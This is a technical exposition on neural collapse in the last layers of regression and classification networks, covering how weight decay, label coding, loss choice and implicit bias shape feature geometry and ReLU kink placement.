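If $c$ is below the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, the optimal weights, features and offset are

$$W=\left(\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}\right)^{1/4}A_+^{1/2}R,\qquad H=\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H}}\;W^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}(Y-\bar Y),\qquad b=\bar y$$

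where $H$ has the features as columns. If $c$ is above $\lambda_1$, the weights and features are all zero, and the network predicts the average target for every input.

The matrix $A_+$ is $A$ with its negative eigenvalues replaced by zero. Andriopoulos and colleagues instead set the last columns of $A^{1/2}$ to zero, which gives the same result when the target components are uncorrelated and sorted by variance. $A_+$ determines the lengths of the output weight vectors and the angles between them, because $WW^{\top}=\sqrt{\lambda_H/\lambda_W}\,A_+$. When $c$ is below $\lambda_n$, this equation is the third condition with $\gamma=c$.

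$R$ is any $n\times d$ matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1. It sets the orientation of the arrangement in the $d$-dimensional feature space. Every orientation is equally good, so two training runs can reach the same shape oriented differently.

The product $\Sigma^{-1/2}(Y-\bar Y)$ contains the whitened targets, transformed so that their components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Multiplying each whitened target by $W^{\top}$ gives a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, so all features lie in the span of those rows, which is the second condition. The span has at most $n$ dimensions, so the first condition follows.

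The ratio $\lambda_H/\lambda_W$ sets the relative size of the weights and features. Increasing $\lambda_H$, the penalty on the features, makes the features shorter and, as long as $c$ is small, the weights longer. Andriopoulos and colleagues observed both changes in trained networks when they increased $\lambda_H$ and held $\lambda_W$ at 0.01.

Multiplying $W$ and $H$ shows that along a direction where the targets have variance $\lambda_j>c$, the predictions keep a fraction $1-\sqrt{c/\lambda_j}$ of the true deviation. The features have variance $\sqrt{\lambda_W/\lambda_H}\,(\sqrt{\lambda_j}-\sqrt c)$ along the corresponding direction. With weak penalties, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the targets rather than to their variance. If one component of the target has nine times the standard deviation of another, its standard deviation in the features is only about three times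 as large. The features keep the order of the targets along each direction but are less stretched overall.

### Why strong regularisation deletes a target

The one-target calculation also shows when a component is kept. Increasing $s$ slightly from 0 lowers the error term at a rate of $\sigma^2/(2\lambda_H)$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\lambda_W/2$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\sigma^2>\lambda_W\lambda_H=c$. With several targets, the same test applies separately to each direction of $\Sigma$. Any direction with variance below $c$ disappears from both the weights and the features, so the features span fewer than $n$ dimensions.

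Andriopoulos, Basnet and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Multivariate Regression*, derived the resulting training error. If $j^*$ directions survive, the average squared error is

$$j^*c+\sum_{j>j^*}\lambda_j$$

so each surviving direction costs $c$ and each deleted one costs its whole variance. In their version of CARLA 2D, the eigenvalues of the target covariance are 209.1 and 0.024. Speed and steering angle are almost uncorrelated, so the large eigenvalue belongs to speed and the small one to steering.

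With both penalties at 0.2, $c$ is 0.04, and the optimal solution keeps speed but predicts the average steering angle for every image. Its error is $0.04+0.024=0.064$, compared with a total variance of 209.1. A network could therefore explain more than 99.9% of the variance in its targets and still be useless for steering. Measuring the steering angle in smaller units would increase its variance and prevent the solution from dropping it, so this part of the geometry depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

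The same paper tested the error formula by whitening the targets before training and reversing the whitening in the predictions. For $c$ below both 1 and $\lambda_n$, the formula gives an error of $nc$ without whitening and $c\sum_j\lambda_j$ with it. Whitening should therefore reduce the error when the average eigenvalue is below 1 and increase it when the average is above 1. The average was at most 0.37 for the three robot datasets and 104.6 for CARLA 2D. As predicted, whitening lowered the training error for the robot datasets and raised it for CARLA. However, the model tended to underestimate the errors, so its qualitative predictions are more reliable than its numerical ones.

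Andriopoulos and colleagues had tested the geometry more directly. They turned off weight decay, penalised the features and output weights as the model does, and removed the last ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the worked example, the features take both positive and negative values, which a ReLU would not allow. They also set $\gamma$ to the predicted value $c$ instead of fitting it. All three conditions still appeared, except when the penalties were very weak. This is better evidence for the third condition than the result with a fitted $\gamma$, although it comes from networks with an unusual form of regularisation.

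### Without weight decay

When both penalties are zero, any $W$ with linearly independent rows can be part of a perfect solution. Let $W^+$ be its pseudo-inverse, which turns each target into the shortest feature vector that predicts it. Andriopoulos and colleagues show that, with no offset, the optimal features are

$$H=W^{+}Y+(I-W^{+}W)Z$$

for any matrix $Z$ at all. The second term is at right angles to every row of $W$, so the output layer does not respond to it. With targets 1, 2 and 3 and $w=(1,0)$, the features $(1,5)$, $(2,-3)$ and $(3,8)$ predict as well as $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,0)$. The points fill a plane in one case and a line in the other.

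Even a tiny penalty removes this freedom. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal features approach the solution with $Z=0$ as both penalties shrink to zero at a fixed ratio. The model therefore has no positive threshold that weight decay must exceed to produce collapse. Its optimum is collapsed for every positive penalty, while infinitely many uncollapsed solutions are optimal when the penalty is exactly zero.

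A rough calculation suggests why trained networks change more gradually. Suppose the features come from a linear layer, $h=Vg$, where $g$ is the output of the layer below. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $V$ is $W^{\top}(\text{prediction}-\text{target})\,g^{\top}$, which changes the features only within the span of the rows of $W$. If that span stays fixed, only weight decay acts on the part of $V$ outside it. With step size $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each gradient descent step multiplies that part by $1-\eta\lambda$.

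For datasets of 20,000 robot examples, Andriopoulos and colleagues trained for about 1.5 million steps with a step size of 0.01. In that time, the unused part of $V$ would shrink to 86% of its starting size with a weight decay of $10^{-5}$, to 22% with $10^{-4}$ and to less than a millionth with $10^{-3}$. These figures are only a rough guide, because real networks have a ReLU at this point and their output weights change during training. Still, a very small weight decay may look like none because training stops before it has much effect. In the experiments, too, features did not collapse with zero or very small weight decay, and collapse appeared as the weight decay increased.

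Weight decay is not the only cause of collapse. In the 2024 experiments, Andriopoulos and colleagues saw slight collapse even without weight decay, which they attribute to gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights. In the 2025 paper, strong dropout (dropout switches off random units during training) could also collapse the features without weight decay, while mild dropout worked against collapse. With mild weight decay, adding layers increased the collapse. On one difficult task, making a simulated humanoid walk using camera images, the features collapsed with no weight decay. So knowing that a regression network was trained without weight decay is not enough to tell whether its features collapsed.

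### Below the last layer

Rangamani and Unal extended the conditions to every layer. A classifier's total feature covariance, $\Sigma_T$, is the sum of the covariance between the class means and the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_W$. They treat variation between classes as signal about the target and variation within classes as noise. In a regression network, they treat variation along the top $n$ principal components of a layer's features as signal and all other variation as noise.

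This gives four conditions that correspond to those for classification. In the table, $\Sigma_H$ is the covariance of a layer's features, and the columns of $U$ are the features' top $n$ principal directions.

| Condition | Collapsed layer of a classifier | Collapsed layer of a regression network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T\to0$ | $1-\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}\Sigma_H U)/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_H\to0$ |
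| Signal and target align | the class means form a simplex | CKA between features and targets is close to 1 |
| Features and weights align | class means and weights point the same way | the top $n$ directions of the features match the top $n$ input directions of the weights |
| Linear predictability | the nearest-mean rule is about as accurate as the network | a linear probe has about the same error as the network |

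The simplex belongs in the second row because it has the same form as the covariance of one-hot labels for classes of equal size. For regression, CKA replaces the exact formula for $WW^{\top}$ with a looser comparison. Under Theorem 4.1, CKA is exactly 1 only if no direction has been deleted and all have equal variance, because the features follow the standard deviations of the targets rather than their variances. The difference is small. With two targets and weak penalties, CKA stays above 0.97.

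A more serious weakness is that CKA gives little weight to targets with low variance. For CARLA 2D in its original units, CKA would be almost exactly 1 even if the features contained no information about steering. A linear probe with a single error value for both targets has the same problem.

Rangamani and Unal also prove that the first two conditions imply the fourth. If the noise share is at most $\epsilon_1$ and CKA is at least $1-\epsilon_2$, then the share of the features' length that the targets cannot explain is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}$. The proof assumes that the signal is spread evenly over its $n$ directions, which is far from true for CARLA 2D. The bound is also on how well the targets explain the features, whereas a probe tests how well the features predict the targets. The probe measurements are therefore still needed as separate evidence.

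They trained the networks listed above and others on synthetic data. They used the noise share to find the first collapsed layer of each network. Collapse extended below the output layer in their experiments, and the four conditions appeared together from the first collapsed layer onwards. Collapse was more likely near the output, but they offer no rule for how many layers it covers. In the collapsed networks, collapse began only after the training and test losses had levelled off.

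Their experiments with weight decay show that one of the conditions can hold without another. On SGEMM, the noise share fell towards zero even without weight decay, although it did so in earlier layers at a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. The features and weights aligned at $10^{-3}$ but not at $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ or zero. A network can therefore have features in a low-dimensional subspace while its weights still respond to other directions.

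On CARLA 2D, deep collapse appeared at a weight decay of 0.005. At 0.0005 and below, the training and test losses were low, but the noise share stayed high and the alignment low, so low error does not show that the layers have collapsed. On synthetic data, a weight decay of $10^{-3}$ also collapsed the layers, but it raised both losses. The same value worked well on SGEMM, so the suitable weight decay depends on the data.

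No theorem yet explains collapse in these deeper layers. Theorem 4.1 covers only the last layer, and its result does not simply extend to a model with more layers. For classifiers with more than two classes, earlier work cited by Rangamani and Unal found lower-rank solutions that do not show neural collapse. Rangamani and Unal suggest that explaining deep regression collapse may require a different model.

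## Whether the labels or the loss cause the difference

The simplex appears with one-hot labels, usually trained with cross-entropy, and the line appears with a single numerical target trained with squared error. To separate the effects of the labels and the loss, one can keep squared error and change the labels, then keep one-hot labels and change the loss. Both cases have exact solutions in the unconstrained feature model, and several groups have also tested the change of loss in real networks.

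### One-hot labels as a regression target

Take $C$ classes of equal size and treat their one-hot labels as ordinary numerical targets with $C$ components. Each component is 1 for a share $1/C$ of the examples and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $1/C-1/C^2$. Two components are never 1 at the same time, which makes their covariance $-1/C^2$. The target covariance is therefore

$$\Sigma=\frac1C\left(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right)$$

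where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Its eigenvalue is zero in the direction of $\mathbf 1$, because the entries of a one-hot label always add up to 1. In each of the $C-1$ perpendicular directions it is $1/C$.

Theorem 4.1, the general solution for regression, requires all eigenvalues to be positive, so the constant direction has to go first. The offset $b$ already predicts the sum of the entries exactly, and any output weights in that direction would only add to the penalty. Let $Q$ be a $C\times(C-1)$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, all at right angles to $\mathbf 1$. The reduced target $Q^{\top}y$ has $C-1$ uncorrelated components, each with variance $1/C$. If $c$, the product of the two penalties $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$, is below $1/C$, the theorem gives

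$$h_i=\kappa\,R^{\top}Q^{\top}(y_i-\bar y),\qquad \kappa=\left(\frac{\lambda_W}{\lambda_H}\right)^{1/4}\sqrt{\sqrt C-C\sqrt c}$$

where $R$ has perpendicular unit rows. Multiplying by $R^{\top}Q^{\top}$ preserves all lengths and angles between centred labels, so the features are a rotated and rescaled copy of those labels. A centred one-hot label has squared length $1-1/C$, and two different ones have inner product $-1/C$. Their cosine is $-1/(C-1)$, which is the simplex.

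The other conditions of neural collapse follow from the same formula. Examples in the same class have the same label, so the formula gives them the same features. The theorem also gives $W\propto QR$, so each row of the output weights points towards the mean of its class. So with one-hot targets, this theorem about regression gives the geometry of a classifier.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) had proved this result directly for classification in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (MSE is mean squared error). Their condition, $\lambda_W\lambda_H<1/(NC)$, is equivalent to $c<1/C$ because they do not divide the penalty on the features by the number of examples $N$. All $C-1$ eigenvalues are equal, so the penalties remove either all the directions or none, whereas strong penalties on the driving data could remove steering and keep speed. Keeping the directions would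 require $c$ below 0.1 for ten equally common age brackets and below about 0.0018 for 568 equally common identities.

The labels affect how three groups of faces (young, middle-aged and old) are arranged. In the earlier example, with targets 1, 2 and 3 and both penalties at 0.1, the groups lie on a line with neighbours about 1.04 apart. With one-hot labels and the same penalties and squared error, they form an equilateral triangle with sides of about 1.69.

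This comparison also raises the number of outputs from one to three, but that increase does not explain the triangle. If the three labels were $(1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2)$ and $(3,3,3)$, the network would still have three outputs, but the target would vary in only one direction and the features would lie on a line. Rangamani and Unal tested this kind of case in trained networks. They used SGEMM data, whose four targets they expected to be correlated strongly enough for one dimension to describe them, and synthetic targets with fewer dimensions than outputs. They report that the collapsed networks learned the lower dimension of the targets.

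### Months on a line, a simplex and a ring

A third code suits quantities that repeat, such as angles. Suppose a network has to predict the month in which a landscape photograph was taken, and every month is equally common. The label could be a number from 1 to 12, a one-hot vector, or an angle $\theta$ that advances by 30 degrees each month, written as $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. Because the angles are evenly spread, the two components are uncorrelated and each has variance $1/2$. The features are therefore again a rotated and rescaled copy of the labels, so they form a ring.

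The table gives the distances between months in the model's optimal features, with the distance from January to February as the unit. The last column gives the value of $c$ above which all features shrink to zero.

| Label code | Outputs | Shape | January to July | January to December | Limit on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 12 | 1 | line | 6 | 11 | 11.9 |
| One-hot | 12 | simplex in 11 dimensions | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |
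| $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ | 2 | ring | 3.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three networks could have the same photographs, feature extractor and loss, but only the ring places December next to January and July far from both.

The ring is a circle only if the target components have equal variance. If most photographs came from around January and July, the cosine might have four times the variance of the sine. With weak penalties, the features would then form an ellipse about 1.4 times as long in the sine direction as in the cosine direction, because the optimal solution stretches the less variable component more. Andriopoulos and colleagues note that when the components are correlated, the angles between features generally differ from those between targets. The geometry therefore depends on both the label code and how often each label occurs, as it does for classifiers with unequal classes.

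Squared error also needs the offset to produce a simplex. The offset subtracts the average label, and without it the network must fit the raw one-hot vectors, which are at right angles to one another. Zhou, Li and colleagues proved that the class means are then at right angles too, so three classes sit at 90 degrees rather than 120. A moderate penalty on the offset does not change the simplex. By their formula, the triangle in the three-group example stays the same up to a penalty strength of about 0.21. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) likewise concludes that under squared error the offset compensates for labels that are not centred. With cross-entropy, the model gives a simplex with or without an offset.

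### One-hot labels with different losses

The derivation of the simplex for cross-entropy relied on convexity and on the symmetry between class names, and many other losses treat the wrong classes alike. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, turned this into a general condition. If $k$ is the correct class, they require a lower bound of the form

$$\text{loss}(s,k)\;\ge\;\phi\Big(\sum_{j\neq k}(s_j-s_k)\Big)$$

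with equality only when all wrong classes have the same score. For cross-entropy, $\phi(t)=\ln\left(1+(C-1)e^{t/(C-1)}\right)$. They also require that $\phi(t)$ plus any positive multiple of $|t|$ has a single minimum, at a value of $t$ that is not positive. For balanced classes and more feature dimensions than classes, they proved that every optimum of the model with such a loss is a simplex with aligned output weights.

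The condition covers two popular variants of cross-entropy. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, so that examples the network already classifies confidently count for less. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot label with equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, the correct entry becomes 0.91 and the others 0.01. This technically changes the labels, but it only shrinks the centred labels by a tenth without changing their shape. Squared error does not satisfy the condition and needs its separate proof.

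Han, Papyan and Donoho, who discovered neural collapse, also ran the main experimental study of squared error, *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (2022). They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with the optimiser settings of their 2020 work. All four conditions of collapse emerged. Final test accuracy ranged from 60.4% for a DenseNet on STL-10 to 99.7% on MNIST. The median rise in test accuracy after a network first fitted every training example was 0.96 percentage points.

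They also split the loss into parts that correspond to the conditions. The part for the arrangement of the class means fell fastest, so the networks spread the classes out early, then compressed each one for the rest of training. Another part, which measures the gap between the actual output weights and the best weights for the current features, became negligible early in training. This supports theories that assume optimal output weights under squared error.

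The ResNet and DenseNet trained on STL-10 were exceptions, sometimes collapsing more slowly or showing different trends. Han and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the larger images. Every dataset had ten classes. Han and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared error needs rescaling to match the accuracy of cross-entropy when there are many classes.

Zhou, You and colleagues used the rescaling and included harder data. They trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet with cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and squared error, setting the squared-error target for the correct class to 15 instead of 1. On CIFAR-10, after 800 passes through the data, the measures of collapse were small for all four losses, and the widest network's test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was nearly the same. Narrower networks and shorter training left noticeable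 differences between the losses, so the paper's claim that the losses are equivalent holds only for large networks after long training.

The larger target may help because it raises the regression theorem's limit on $c$. Multiplying the labels by 15 multiplies their variance by 225, so the limit for 100 classes rises from 0.01 to 2.25. Zhou, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on plots of the loss around the simplex. With plain squared error, the loss is steep when a feature vector changes length and flat when it changes direction, although only the direction determines the predicted class in their simplified setting. Rescaling makes the loss steeper when the direction changes. In their experiments on miniImageNet, more rescaling brought both stronger collapse and better accuracy.

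Later work found the common endpoint on easy data, but not always on harder data. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction, in two ResNets, a DenseNet and a vision transformer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all three measures approached zero with both losses. On CIFAR-100, the measures for the simplex and for aligned weights stayed away from zero with stochastic gradient descent but approached it with AdamW. On that dataset, the optimiser affected the final geometry more than the choice between the two losses did.

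Some losses do not produce collapse. Zhou, You and colleagues point to losses designed to preserve variety within each class. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) reports that the optimal solutions for label smoothing are also not collapsed when the features have a fixed length and the factor that scales the scores is large enough. A likely reason is that the loss with smoothed labels is lowest at a finite gap between the correct score and the others, and a simplex with a large fixed scale makes that gap too large.

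### What the loss changes

Without regularisation, the weights and features grow without limit under cross-entropy, but squared error on the same one-hot labels has solutions of finite size. As both penalties shrink together to zero, the sides of the squared-error triangle grow only from 1.69 to about 1.86. Cross-entropy therefore causes the unbounded growth, although comparing classification with regression can make the task look like the cause.

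The speed of convergence depends on both the loss and the labels. Han and colleagues found that the spread within classes usually shrank faster with squared error than in their earlier cross-entropy runs. Consistent with this, Rupa's small networks reached the threshold for collapse only after a switch to squared error. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports faster convergence with label smoothing than with plain cross-entropy.

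For a model without hidden layers, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives that applying squared error to softmax probabilities multiplies the speed of learning by $\frac{C}{C-1}\,p(1-p)$ compared with cross-entropy. With ten classes and an initial probability of 0.1, the factor is 0.1, so learning starts at a tenth of the speed. Han and colleagues applied squared error to the raw scores, where this factor does not arise.

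Networks with the same geometry on training data can behave differently on unfamiliar data. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found strong collapse with both losses, but squared error was 6.74 percentage points worse at detecting inputs from outside the training distribution and 17.71 points worse at generalising to other datasets. Squared error was sensitive to its settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

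The two losses can produce different geometry when the features have fewer than $C-1$ dimensions. In the model, squared error then keeps as many directions of the simplex as fit, and every choice of directions has the same loss. Four classes in two dimensions could form a square, or two of them could land on the same point. Cross-entropy would be higher in the second arrangement because the network could not tell those two classes apart. Zhou, Li and colleagues saw a corresponding difference in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With squared error, too few dimensions reduced both training and test accuracy and left more examples on the boundaries between classes, while cross-entropy performed similarly at every number of dimensions they tried.

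Different losses can also produce different features when labels are noisy. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) studies two classes that no classifier can predict with more than about 75% accuracy. A one-dimensional feature trained with hinge loss, which rewards only a safe margin on the correct side of the decision boundary, was enough to reach almost that accuracy. But the feature lost information about how probable each class was, and an output layer trained on it with cross-entropy did worse than a network with the full input. This result does not distinguish cross-entropy from squared error, since the class probabilities are the best prediction under both.

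### When inputs resemble one another

In the model, the label code determines the shape of the last layer's geometry, while the usual losses mostly affect its size and how quickly training reaches it. The model's main weakness here is that it treats the features as free variables and so ignores how similar the inputs are.

Zhou, Li and colleagues cite work in which large networks fitted random labels and still collapsed, which suggests that this freedom is realistic on training data. Theory with real inputs supports the collapse within each class. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that in a three-layer network trained with squared error, the features of each class lie close together whenever the loss and its gradient are both small, and that gradient training reaches such points. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) ties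 the features to those of the layer below and finds that the spread within classes still falls during training. Neither result establishes that the classes end up equally far apart, which is what distinguishes a simplex from an ordered line.

A small calculation shows how similarity between inputs could restore the order. Replace the free features with a linear layer, $h=Vg$, where $g$ holds fixed features from the layer below, scaled so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Keep squared error, penalise $V$ instead of $h$, and let $c$ be the product of the penalties on $W$ and $V$. The optimal solution now keeps a direction of the labels only if

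$$\lambda_j\,\rho_j>c$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the labels in that direction and $\rho_j$ is the share of it that a linear function of $g$ can predict. Free features correspond to $\rho_j=1$ everywhere.

For three equal age groups with one-hot labels, $\lambda_j$ is $1/3$ in both directions. Suppose $g$ predicts 90% of the variance between young and old, but only 10% of the variance between the middle-aged and the other two groups together. With both penalties at 0.1, the young group's average features are 1.94 times as far from the old group's as from the middle-aged group's. This ratio would be 1 if the averages formed a simplex and 2 if they were evenly spaced on a line. If $c$ rises above 0.033, the weaker direction disappears and the class averages lie exactly on a line in order of age, even though the labels contain no order.

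The label code therefore determines the shape by itself only when the layers below can separate every group about equally well. Test images can show how far a network falls short of this, because training never adjusted their features directly. Han and colleagues found that the spread within classes shrank much more slowly on test images than on training images, and generally remained larger on harder datasets.

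## The hidden units that small networks learn under each objective

The unconstrained feature model leaves out the weights that compute the features. In a network with one hidden layer and a single number as input, those weights can be plotted on a graph. Stewart and colleagues used such networks to compare the hidden units that regression and classification favour. Their comparison, like most of this kind, changes the labels, the loss and the number of outputs all at once.

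### Ramps and kinks

A hidden unit in this network multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $v$, adds an offset $u$ and applies a ReLU. Its output is $(vx+u)_+$, where $(z)_+$ means the larger of $z$ and 0. The graph is a ramp, flat on one side of the point $c=-u/v$ and rising steadily on the other. The point $c$ is the unit's kink. Moving the steepness $|v|$ into the output weight gives every ramp a slope of size 1, and the network becomes

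$$f(x)=\sum_j \beta_j\,\big(s_j(x-c_j)\big)_+$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the ramp rises to the right and $-1$ if it rises to the left. The rescaled output weight $\beta_j$ is a number for regression and a vector with one entry per class for classification. The function $f$ is straight between kinks, and unit $j$ changes its slope by $\beta_j$ at $c_j$.

The kinks also shape the internal geometry. As $x$ moves across the data, the features trace a path that can bend only at a kink. The path is made of a few straight segments if the kinks all sit at a few points, and it bends all the way along if they are spread out.

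### A preference for small output weights

Thousands of ramps can fit the same data in infinitely many ways, so the result depends on implicit bias, the tendency of gradient training to pick a particular one of these solutions. In these networks, the bias is toward small weights. Doubling $v$ and $u$ while halving the output weight leaves the function unchanged, so training can shrink the weights in one layer and enlarge those in the other. For each ramp, the sum of squared weights is smallest when its weights in the two layers have equal size, and it then equals twice the product of those sizes. Keeping this sum small across all ramps therefore amounts to keeping the total size of the rescaled output weights small, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

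For regression, Stewart and colleagues study the problem

$$\min\sum_j|\beta_j|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

and for classification

$$\min\sum_j\lVert\beta_j\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{y_i}(x_i)-f_l(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every wrong class } l$$

Under regression the network must match every target exactly, while under classification it only has to score the correct class at least 1 above the others. The margin of 1 fixes the scale of the weights, which would otherwise be undetermined because under cross-entropy without weight decay they keep growing and only their proportions settle.

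Both problems idealise real training. The regression problem comes from *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022), which proves that training from tiny initial weights reaches the smallest-norm fit when the inputs are at right angles. Treating the offset as an extra input fixed at 1 turns each one-dimensional input into a vector with two entries, and at most two such vectors can be at right angles. The proof therefore does not cover one-dimensional datasets with more than two points, although Stewart and colleagues say that experiments show the same bias towards the smallest-norm fit. They take the classification problem from a theorem by Chizat and Bach about infinitely wide networks, and extend the theorem to several classes partly by an informal argument.

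They also simplify how the problems count weight. In the original results, a unit's size includes its offset, so a ramp of slope 1 with its kink at $c$ adds $\sqrt{1+c^2}$ to the total weight. In the simplified problems, it adds 1 wherever the kink is. For inputs between $-1$ and 1, the difference is at most 41%.

### Where the kinks can go

Let the inputs be in order, $-1=x_1<\dots<x_n=1$, and let $m_i$ be the slope of the straight line from data point $i$ to data point $i+1$. For regression, define the candidate set

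$$R_{\text{reg}}=\{x_1,x_n\}\cup\{x_i:\ m_{i-1}\neq m_i\}$$

which contains the end points and every point where the slope of the data changes. For classification, with $y_i$ now a class label, define

$$R_{\text{class}}=\{x_1,x_n\}\cup\{x_i:\ y_{i-1},\,y_i,\,y_{i+1}\ \text{are not all equal}\}$$

which contains the end points and every point with a differently labelled neighbour. Theorem 6.1 of Stewart and colleagues states that the regression problem has an optimal solution with all its kinks in $R_{\text{reg}}$, and the classification problem has one with all its kinks in $R_{\text{class}}$.

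Their proof uses duality, but a direct argument gives the idea. Suppose a kink lies between two neighbouring inputs, at $c=\theta x_i+(1-\theta)x_{i+1}$. At every training input $x$,

$$(x-c)_+=\theta\,(x-x_i)_++(1-\theta)\,(x-x_{i+1})_+$$

Two kinks, one at each neighbouring training input, can therefore replace the kink between them without changing any training output or the total weight, so all kinks can be placed at training inputs.

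We can narrow the choice further by deleting every training point outside the candidate set and solving the smaller problem. Its solution is straight between the remaining points. In regression, the deleted points lie on the same straight stretches, so the solution still passes through them. In classification, each deleted point lies in a run of equal labels whose two ends remain. The correct score leads by at least 1 at both ends, and therefore at every point between them. The solution thus satisfies the deleted constraints too, and since deleting constraints cannot raise the minimum, it is also optimal for the full data.

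The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal solution has this form. Others may have kinks elsewhere, and an optimal solution need not use every candidate.

### The example of $|x|$

For $y=|x|$ at the eleven inputs $-1,-0.8,\dots,1$, the slope changes only at 0, so $R_{\text{reg}}$ contains only $-1$, 0 and 1. The best solution uses only the point 0. It consists of two ramps with kinks there, $(x)_++(-x)_+$, which sum to $|x|$ and have a total weight of 2. No solution can have a smaller total weight, because the slope must rise from $-1$ to 1 and a ramp of weight $\beta$ changes it by only $\beta$.

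Cutting the target into three bins centred at 0, 0.5 and 1 gives the labels 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 from left to right. Every input except 0 is an end point or has a neighbour with a different label. $R_{\text{class}}$ therefore contains ten of the eleven points and leaves out 0, the one that regression uses.

A classifier can work with fewer than ten kinks. The three scores $3-10|x|$, 0 and $10|x|-7$ clear every margin with kinks only at $-1$, 0 and 1, and the ramps from the two ends supply the constants. After the best common shift of the scores, the total weight of this solution is about 35.5. Kinks at $\pm0.2$, $\pm0.6$ and $\pm1$ can clear the margins with a total of about 31.9. Both solutions clear the margins, so the kinks move away from 0 and towards the label changes because of the preference for small weights.

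The classifier's scores are also much steeper than the regression function, whose slope is never steeper than 1. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the score of class 2 minus that of class 1 has to rise from -1 or lower to 1 or higher, an average slope of at least 10. This steepness resembles the stretching near class boundaries in the theory of category learning.

Regression can also have the larger candidate set. For $y=x^2$ at the same inputs, the slope changes at every interior point, so $R_{\text{reg}}$ contains all eleven, while $R_{\text{class}}$ contains eight with the same three bins. The contrast in the $|x|$ example depends on a target made of a few straight pieces and on bins narrow enough to produce many label changes. Noise in the targets would also put almost every point in $R_{\text{reg}}$.

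Classification with few label changes can also need few hidden units. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) cites a result on one-dimensional classification in which a network with $r$ hidden units generates the labels. The number of distinct units the trained network needs is only proportional to $r$.

### The kink experiment

Stewart and colleagues tested the idea on a target of two large and two small triangles, generated by a network with nine hidden units and ranging from 0 to 1. They used 250 training points, 250 validation points and 50 bins. The regression candidate set had 18 points. It can contain more points than the generating network's nine kinks because a kink between two training points changes the slope at both.

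| | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Hidden units | 10,000 | 500 |
| Outputs | 1 | 50 |
| Weights in total | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| Candidate kink points | 18 | 230 |
| Mean validation error | 0.0455 | 0.0121 |
| Best and worst run | 0.0370 and 0.0685 | 0.0086 and 0.0154 |

The errors are root mean squared errors over 30 random initialisations. The researchers converted the classifier's output to a number by averaging the bin centres, weighted by probability. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model. The worst classifier had less than half the error of the best regression network.

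In the worst regression run, the network missed the small triangles because its kinks had gathered near the peaks of the large ones, leaving none near the small peaks. The classifier's kinks were much more evenly spread. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a sparse set of useful kinks is harder to find through training, and offer this as one possible explanation of why binning can improve accuracy.

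The theorem does not establish this explanation, because it describes the lightest network among those that fit every target, and these regression networks failed to fit the targets at all. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the link between candidate sets and training difficulty is only empirical. The two models' hidden layers also differed in width by a factor of 20, which kept the total number of weights similar.

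A second experiment removed the difference in width by giving both networks 500 hidden units. Both learned from 625 points on a square grid, and the classifier used 25 bins. With two inputs, each unit's ramp begins along a line instead of at a kink. The regression network had few lines, while the classifier's covered the square more evenly. The target came from a network with only three hidden units, so this case also favoured sparse regression. The result suggests that the contrast extends beyond one dimension, the only case the proof covers.

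### Why extra width may not help

Later theory gives a possible mechanism for the poor fit. When the initial weights are very small, hidden units first turn towards a few shared directions and only then grow, a process known as early alignment. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives an example with three training points in which training with squared error ends at the least-squares line instead of a perfect fit, even with infinitely many hidden units. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves a similar result for larger datasets of a restricted kind, where a network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution once the number of examples exceeds roughly $d^3\log d$, with $d$ the number of entries in each input.

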